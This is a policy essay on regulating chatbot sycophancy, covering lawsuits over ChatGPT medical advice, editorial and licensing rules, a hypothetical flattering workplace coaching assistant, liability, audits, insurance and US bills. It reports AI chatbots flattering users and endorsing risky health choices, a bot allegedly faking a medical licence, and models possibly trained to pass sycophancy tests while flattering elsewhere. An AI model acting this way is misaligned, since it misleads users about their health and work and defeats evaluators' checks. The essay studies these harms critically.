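Several lawsuits in California make a similar argument about medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a different condition, drew up a "personalized recovery plan" and repeatedly assured him that symptoms such as dizziness were not serious. He also alleges that his doctors blamed the clot on the long inactivity that resulted from following its advice. In the complaint, as quoted by FindLaw, he contends that friends, family and doctors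 would have challenged some of his decisions, while ChatGPT always told him he was right. OpenAI responded that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with severe epilepsy who died in 2026, sued OpenAI in October. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in 2025. The chatbot allegedly helped her reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures and reassured her about warning signs. Her parents accuse the company of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting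 ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, makes the same accusation over advice about drugs.

Licensing laws could help these claimants because a court may treat the breach of a safety law as carelessness in itself. The claimants would then not need to prove how a careful AI company behaves, though they would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury. The Nelson family also relies on a newer California law that prohibits AI from making its advice appear to come from a licensed professional. A chatbot that never poses as a doctor could comply with that law and still tell patients what they want to hear.

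Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI fits such a rule better. The state alleges that the company's chatbots claimed to be licensed professionals, and that one invented a licence number. Cooley (2026) explains that Pennsylvania prohibits both practising medicine without authorization and falsely claiming to be authorized. Proving that a chatbot claimed to be a doctor is easier than deciding when ordinary health information becomes medical practice.

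### Answers that no editor reads

A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so rivals, experts and the people it describes can all find its mistakes. A chatbot's answers are private and differ from user to user, and nobody at the company reads most of them before they go out. A complaints body would also receive few complaints about flattery, because people who take a flattering reply for a neutral one have no reason to complain. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier discusses an example from research by Cheng and colleagues. A user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

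A regulator could test chatbots itself instead of waiting for complaints, and judge many answers as a whole, as Ofcom can judge a series of programmes. The person in charge would approve the training goals, the system prompt and the release, and be responsible for the resulting pattern without having to read every answer. Companies could also issue corrections. After its flattering update, OpenAI could have told everyone who used ChatGPT during those days that the chatbot's assessments had been too generous and that they might want to ask again. It would have needed to know only when people used the service, not what their conversations contained.

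Regulators have adapted broadcasting rules to new formats before. Ofcom has proposed a code for the BBC's online material that replaces references to "a programme" with "an online item". According to the law firm Wiggin, the code would give Ofcom binding powers where it could previously only offer opinions. But an online item is the same for everyone who opens it, while a chatbot's answers vary, so an AI code would need a bigger change, from judging individual items to judging how often answers breach the standards.

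Private, personal answers also make a chatbot more like an adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a man publish investment newsletters without registering as an adviser because they gave every reader the same general information, not advice tailored to a client. A chatbot that has read a user's symptoms or contract does tailor its answers to that user. AI companies therefore can't easily use the privacy of those answers to avoid both editorial and professional standards.

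### Who would lose free advice

MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. On this view, a company whose chatbot answers a personal legal or medical question is practising law or medicine without a licence. MacCarthy doubts that disclaimers should protect the company, and compares them to a car maker's warning that the brakes sometimes fail.

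The rule is simple, but a company might comply by refusing all such questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a professional. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. Some of those people may have had good claims and nobody else to help them. Winters is asking for chatbots that refuse to diagnose or recommend treatment, which would also affect users whom ChatGPT would have correctly told to see a doctor.

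The evidence on health advice doesn't settle how much people would lose if chatbots had to refuse to give it. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomized Oxford study of more than 1,200 people, in which those who used chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, about as often as people using a search engine. When researchers gave the chatbots the full details, they identified the condition in 94% of cases. The users had left out symptoms, and the chatbots hadn't asked about them. The study used older models, but it suggests that a duty to ask questions might help patients more than a duty to refuse.

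*Designed to Agree* proposes a compromise. Before recommending action in a particular case or drafting a legal document, a chatbot would slow down, ask for missing facts, separate the user's claims from the record and present the counterarguments. If the user faced a deadline or possible criminal charges, or already had a lawyer, it would stop and refer them to a professional. Under this proposal, Dela Torre could still have learned how courts treat a signed release. The referral rule might be too cautious for people who face a deadline because they couldn't find a lawyer.

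### Free speech and official truth

Much of the British system would be hard to copy in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld a duty of fairness for broadcasters in 1969 because radio frequencies were scarce, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Chatbots don't use scarce frequencies, so courts would probably treat a government accuracy code for them more like the Florida law. Officials with the power to punish inaccurate answers could also use it against answers they dislike. MacCarthy replies that companies should have whatever free-speech defences a human adviser would have. Those defences protect general discussion better than tailored advice, which states already regulate through licensing and malpractice law.

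A rule based on the preference test would avoid some of this danger. The government would only have to decide whether a chatbot's assessment changed because the user wanted it to, not whether a lawyer was right or an essay was good. But it would still be regulating how a company's product answers people, and a court might object to that.

Companies could instead bind themselves by contract to a code, as British newspapers did. They would promise candour, name someone responsible and let an outside body test their models and publish the results. A state could then use consumer law against a company that broke its promise, without writing any rules about speech. But joining would be voluntary, and a company that expected its model to fail the test would have good reason to stay out.

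## Where do gaps in oversight form, and what could close them?

Suppose a logistics company with 60,000 employees in the United States, Germany and Britain introduces a coaching assistant in January 2027. It builds the assistant on a general model rented from a developer, and employees use it to rehearse presentations and get comments on their work. For a year, the comments are slightly too generous, partly because of how the developer trained the model and partly because the company's system prompt includes an instruction to be encouraging.

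Any employee who passes a yearly skills assessment earns a $10,000 bonus. Normally 10,000 people fail. This year 12,000 do, because some stopped practising once the assistant told them they were ready. The assistant has cost 2,000 employees a total of $20 million, but nobody can tell which 2,000, and most of those who failed remember the assistant as helpful.

| Law or code | Who might have to answer | Where the claim stops |
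|---|---|---|
| US tort law | The developer and the employer | The loss is purely financial, and the chance that flattery caused any one failure is only 17% |
| EU product liability | The developer, and the employer as maker of the assistant | A lost bonus is not damage to health, property or data |
| Platform law (the DSA) | Nobody | An internal tool is not a very large platform or search engine |
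| EU AI Act | The employer and the developer | A private coach may not count as high-risk, and friendly comments may not count as manipulation |
| British editorial codes | Nobody | Neither company is a newspaper or a broadcaster |

Some of these results depend on details of the story. If the overpraise had made a German employee clinically ill, product liability law would apply. If managers could read the assistant's comments, the AI Act would probably treat the assistant as a high-risk system for evaluating workers, although those duties begin only in December 2027. As a private coach, the assistant may fall outside the Act's categories, and Reed and colleagues note that such systems largely escape it. Consumer law offers little help either, because the employees didn't buy anything.

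Most of these failures have the same few causes. Lawmakers set thresholds with severe, single events in mind, and courts want separate proof for each claimant. The law sorts the parts of a service into different categories, even though those parts work together. The companies under scrutiny hold most of the evidence, and some duties fall on whoever knows least about the model.

### Thresholds for disasters

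A regulator with a small staff has good reason to ask for reports of only the worst incidents, but laws limited to those incidents would miss the lost bonuses. So would some of the newer proposals. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic submitted to American lawmakers. Under it, the government could block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. If every threshold is of this kind, no authority hears about a small harm that affects many people.

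Lawmakers could also require companies to report trends, as the EU already does for medical devices. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious individually if it could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Under a similar rule, an AI developer might measure every three months how often its model's assessments change when users hint at what they want, and report any significant rise.

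The main objection is that identifying a trend requires something to count. A device manufacturer can count complaints, but people seldom complain about flattery. Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies track complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics. These statistics could easily mislead, because complaints would fall whether a model became less flattering or its flattery became harder to notice. Counts based on tests would be more reliable.

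A company could still restart the series whenever it changed its method. Georgetown Law criticizes OpenAI for publishing figures on users' mental health with the warning that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones." A useful rule would require a company to run the old method alongside the new one for a while, so readers could tell whether the model had changed or only the measurement.

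### Proof one person at a time

With only statistical evidence, all 12,000 employees who failed the assessment would lose in an American court, because the chance that the assistant was to blame is one in six for each of them. Under proportional liability, each would receive a sixth of their loss, or about $1,667. Those responsible for the assistant would pay

$$12{,}000 \times \$10{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \$20 \text{ million}$$

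instead of nothing. This equals the harm the assistant caused, so it would be worth spending up to $20 million to prevent it.

Some American courts already do something similar for patients. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor negligently failed to detect a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began, so he would probably have died even with proper care. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the damages for his death, but limited its decision to medical malpractice.

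A better-known precedent fits the coaching assistant less well. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. California's supreme court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

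The victim in *Sindell* couldn't identify the manufacturer, whereas the logistics company's employees know who made the assistant but not which of them it harmed. Market-share liability would be more useful to people who had used several chatbots over the years and could no longer tell which had misled them. Even then, market share alone would be a poor way to divide liability, because chatbots aren't interchangeable, as pills are. Suppose one model has 80% of the market and flatters in 5% of its answers, while another has 20% and flatters in 20%. Both produce the same number of flattering answers, but the first model's maker would pay four times as much.

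Proportional liability is also a poor way to compensate people. The 2,000 employees the assistant harmed would recover only a sixth of their losses, while about $16.7 million would go to people who would have failed anyway. Supporters can argue that it gives companies the right incentive, but a regulator could create the same incentive with a single $20 million penalty, without handling 12,000 claims.

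The damages also depend heavily on an estimate of how much the assistant raised the risk of failure. If it multiplied the risk by 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same 12,000 claims would be worth about $11 million, and if it multiplied the risk by 1.3, about $28 million. Each side would hire experts to argue over differences of 0.1. Lawmakers would also have to let people sue over purely financial losses, which they may be reluctant to do for every product that gives advice.

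### One service in several categories

The DSA may cover a comment from ChatGPT but not an identical one from the coaching assistant, even if both come from the same model.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found a similar problem with "AI companions". Many state bills target chatbots marketed for emotional support. The commission concluded that it makes little sense to separate these from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. It recommends regulating design features rather than content, and lists sycophancy among the features that concern it.

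A duty could apply to the model itself instead of depending on the categories. Georgetown Law wants companies to commit publicly to releasing safety test results, including results for sycophancy, before each rollout. If the law required these releases, the logistics company could compare models before renting one and check whether an update was likely to make its assistant more flattering.

Developers would need to compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 9% of its answers, and each monthly update adds half a percentage point. A tester would need about 53,000 answers from each version to reliably detect one of these increases. After 12 updates the rate would be 15%, and about 460 answers from each of the first and latest versions would be enough to detect the difference.

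The strongest objection is that developers would train their models to pass the test. A model might learn to ignore hints in questions that resemble the published ones and still flatter people elsewhere. An outside body could keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, though a developer whose model failed would then find it harder to check whether the test was fair. Testing the model alone would also not measure the effect of the logistics company's prompt, so the company would have to repeat the test on its finished assistant.

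In the United States, a requirement to publish results might also face a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A sycophancy score would be more like a measurement than an opinion on a controversial subject, so a court might treat it differently. But a developer could argue that experts disagree about how to define sycophancy, as Ye and colleagues found in their survey.

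### Evidence in the hands of the accused

To connect the assistant with the failed assessments, employees would need the developer's tests, the company's prompt and the company's records of who passed. The company could measure the effect by giving about 2,100 randomly chosen employees the usual assistant and another 2,100 a less flattering one, and comparing how many passed. But if the comparison clearly showed that the usual assistant lowered the pass rate, that would be evidence against the company.

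JCOTS describes the same imbalance of information across the industry. It found little evidence that could establish how a chatbot's design affects a whole population, and argued that a lack of public data had delayed action on social media. Lawmakers who wait for proof may wait a long time, because only the companies can produce it.

If the burden of proof were reversed, the companies would have to show that the assistant did not cause an employee's failure. The result would depend on whether anyone had studied this.

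| Rule | Each of the 12,000 claimants receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants must prove causation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Companies must disprove causation and have no study | $10,000 | $120 million |
| Companies must disprove causation and have a study | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional liability, based on a study | $1,667 | $20 million |

With a study, the companies could show an 83% chance that something else was to blame for any one employee's harm. A reversed burden of proof would therefore encourage them to produce the evidence, then let them use it to avoid paying. It would work better combined with proportional liability, so that companies without a study would face the full $120 million and companies with one would pay for the harm it found. In this example, the study would save them $100 million.

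The objection to reversing the burden of proof is that some companies can't produce the evidence. A firm with 300 customers could not run a trial of 4,200 people, and might have to pay for every disappointment that followed its advice, including those it didn't cause, so it might stop offering coaching. Lawmakers could limit the rule to companies with enough users to run a trial, but then the developer would often have to run it, because it has users across many deployers. It would need those deployers' help to learn what happened to people afterwards.

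Outside assessors could examine some of the evidence before anyone sues. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

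An outside assessor could have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI was preparing the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. An assessor with access to the A/B test and the testers' objections could have asked why no check measured flattery. One who compared several releases might also notice a mild distortion that would never attract public attention.

But the comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the AI companies look stronger than it is. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, because they have legal authority to be there. The AI companies invited their assessors, and OpenAI's assessors work within a scope that they and the company agreed on. If that scope covers only dangers such as deception or loss of control, there may be nobody checking how the model comments on employees' work. Assessors at a developer also don't see the logistics company's prompt or its bonus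 records.

The federal government has started to push developers in the same direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A deadline makes outside scrutiny harder to refuse, but a developer that hires its own auditor still has some influence over who does the audit and how thorough it is.

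### Duties for those who know least

If the coaching assistant did count as high-risk, the AI Act would require the logistics company, from December 2027, to follow the supplier's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if it had reason to think the system posed a risk. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to have a process, not to achieve a result. They also explain that the documentation a general model's developer provides is generic. A developer must describe known biases in its training data, for example, but doesn't have to predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

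The logistics company could therefore follow instructions that never mention flattery, check its logs for errors and abuse, and find no reason to suspend anything, even though the developer might have found the problem in an afternoon.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a developer could remove the tilt from its model for $2 million, which would help all 100 employers that use it for coaching. If each employer instead had to test and correct its own assistant for $100,000, the total would be $10 million, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if most of the tilt comes from the employer's request for encouragement, the employer could fix it for almost nothing by deleting the request.

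This makes the rule hard to apply, because a court must know where the flattery came from before it can say who could have avoided it most cheaply. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested the more practical question of who was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it and then act on the answer. For a model's general tendency to flatter, that is usually the developer.

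If the developer always had to pay, employers could ask for as much encouragement as their staff enjoyed without bearing the cost. A sensible compromise would hold the developer responsible by default, but let it shift responsibility to the deployer by showing that the deployer's changes caused the flattery. The EU's product liability law already does something like this for component makers, though only for the kinds of damage it covers.

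Contracts can undo any of these arrangements if the developer can make its customers promise to cover its losses. A template bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, would void clauses that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. It would also allow class actions and ban forced arbitration. People would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help those who are slow to connect a loss with a chatbot.

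The bill would also make frontier developers strictly liable, but that alone wouldn't help the logistics company's employees much. They could show carelessness fairly easily if a developer had never tested for a well-known fault. Their difficulty is proving that the fault caused their harm, which claimants normally still have to do under strict liability.

Regulators can also directly supervise the companies that control AI models, not only the firms that rent them. Reed and colleagues expect Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" to its financial system by the end of 2026, which would place some of the duties of regulated firms on those providers. Because these rules are meant to keep the financial system stable, regulators would be more likely to catch a model that crashed than one that overpraised a trainee.

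### When insurers withdraw

Insurance can make liability more effective. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes has a reason to inspect the company's products and charge more to cover dangerous ones. But many American insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

The law firm Fenwick describes an exclusion introduced in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for insurers. Under it, a business's general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three ISO exclusions, which insurers file with state regulators before using. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports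 that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-licensed insurer offered a replacement for the lost cover.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. Such a market could also make AI safer if insurers set conditions for cover, which they can't do for risks they exclude.

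These exclusions would make little difference to the lost bonuses, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to property. They matter more when a small firm's chatbot contributes to someone's illness or death. An uninsured firm may not have enough money to pay, so an insurance contract the victim never saw could leave them looking for another company to sue.

The exclusions are reasonable because a fault in one popular model could lead to claims against thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers have little experience from which to estimate how often that will happen. Fenwick compares the exclusions to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered computer attacks without mentioning them. Insurers then excluded the attacks, and later sold separate cover for them. AI insurance may develop in the same way.

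Developers could also insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Since members would pay for one another's failures, each would have a reason to care how the others behaved. That incentive would be weak for flattery, however, because a harm that almost nobody notices leads to very few claims.

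### What Congress might change

In the United States, oversight depends heavily on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, because states have been the most active regulators of chatbots. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS, even though a White House executive order had discouraged burdensome state AI laws. Because the order exempted child safety, several states concentrated on minors. Ten of the laws have specific provisions for minors, which do little for an adult using a coaching assistant at work.

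Congress has considered going further than the executive order. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It largely left deployment and consumer uses to the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support this one.

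Dividing the law between development and deployment would work poorly for flattery, because a state could regulate the logistics company's request for encouragement but not the training that made the model so responsive to it. A weak state rule might even make matters worse, as in Laufer and colleagues' model, where the developer does less because it knows the deployer must make up the difference.

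Later drafts took different approaches. A July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). That would have left more room for state rules on ordinary flattery. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

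The wording of a federal clause limiting state AI rules could affect lawsuits as well as regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from adding their own "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked injured patients' ordinary negligence and product liability claims. A broad clause on AI might similarly remove the claims that people can now bring against developers, without replacing them.

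As of early December 2026, none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress had passed, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released its draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor for state laws, "not a ceiling", in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

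The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule suits a case where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing a task for a customer. The victim has no contract with the developer and may not know which model was involved, and without the rule the developer could say that it never intended the break-in.

It fits the coaching assistant much less well. The developer probably didn't intend the flattery, and the employee could claim to be a third party because the developer's customer is the employer. But the employee was using the assistant, and a generous comment is hard to describe as an action against the person who asked for it. Even if a court accepted the third-party argument, the employee would still have to show that the comment caused the failed assessment, unless the law also changed the rules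 of proof.

Other politicians also favour liability, for different reasons. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Trump administration has emphasized existing laws. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland finds few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay, or how careful a developer must be. Relying on existing law would leave the logistics company's employees in the same position as now.

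The SAFE AI Act's testing rules and safety standards might do more about flattery than its liability rule. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. If those standards limited sycophancy, a developer would have to deal with the tilt before any employee saw a comment, and nobody would have to prove who had lost a bonus because of it. The Commerce Department would first have to decide that overpraise was a safety problem. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, long after the coaching assistant's first year.
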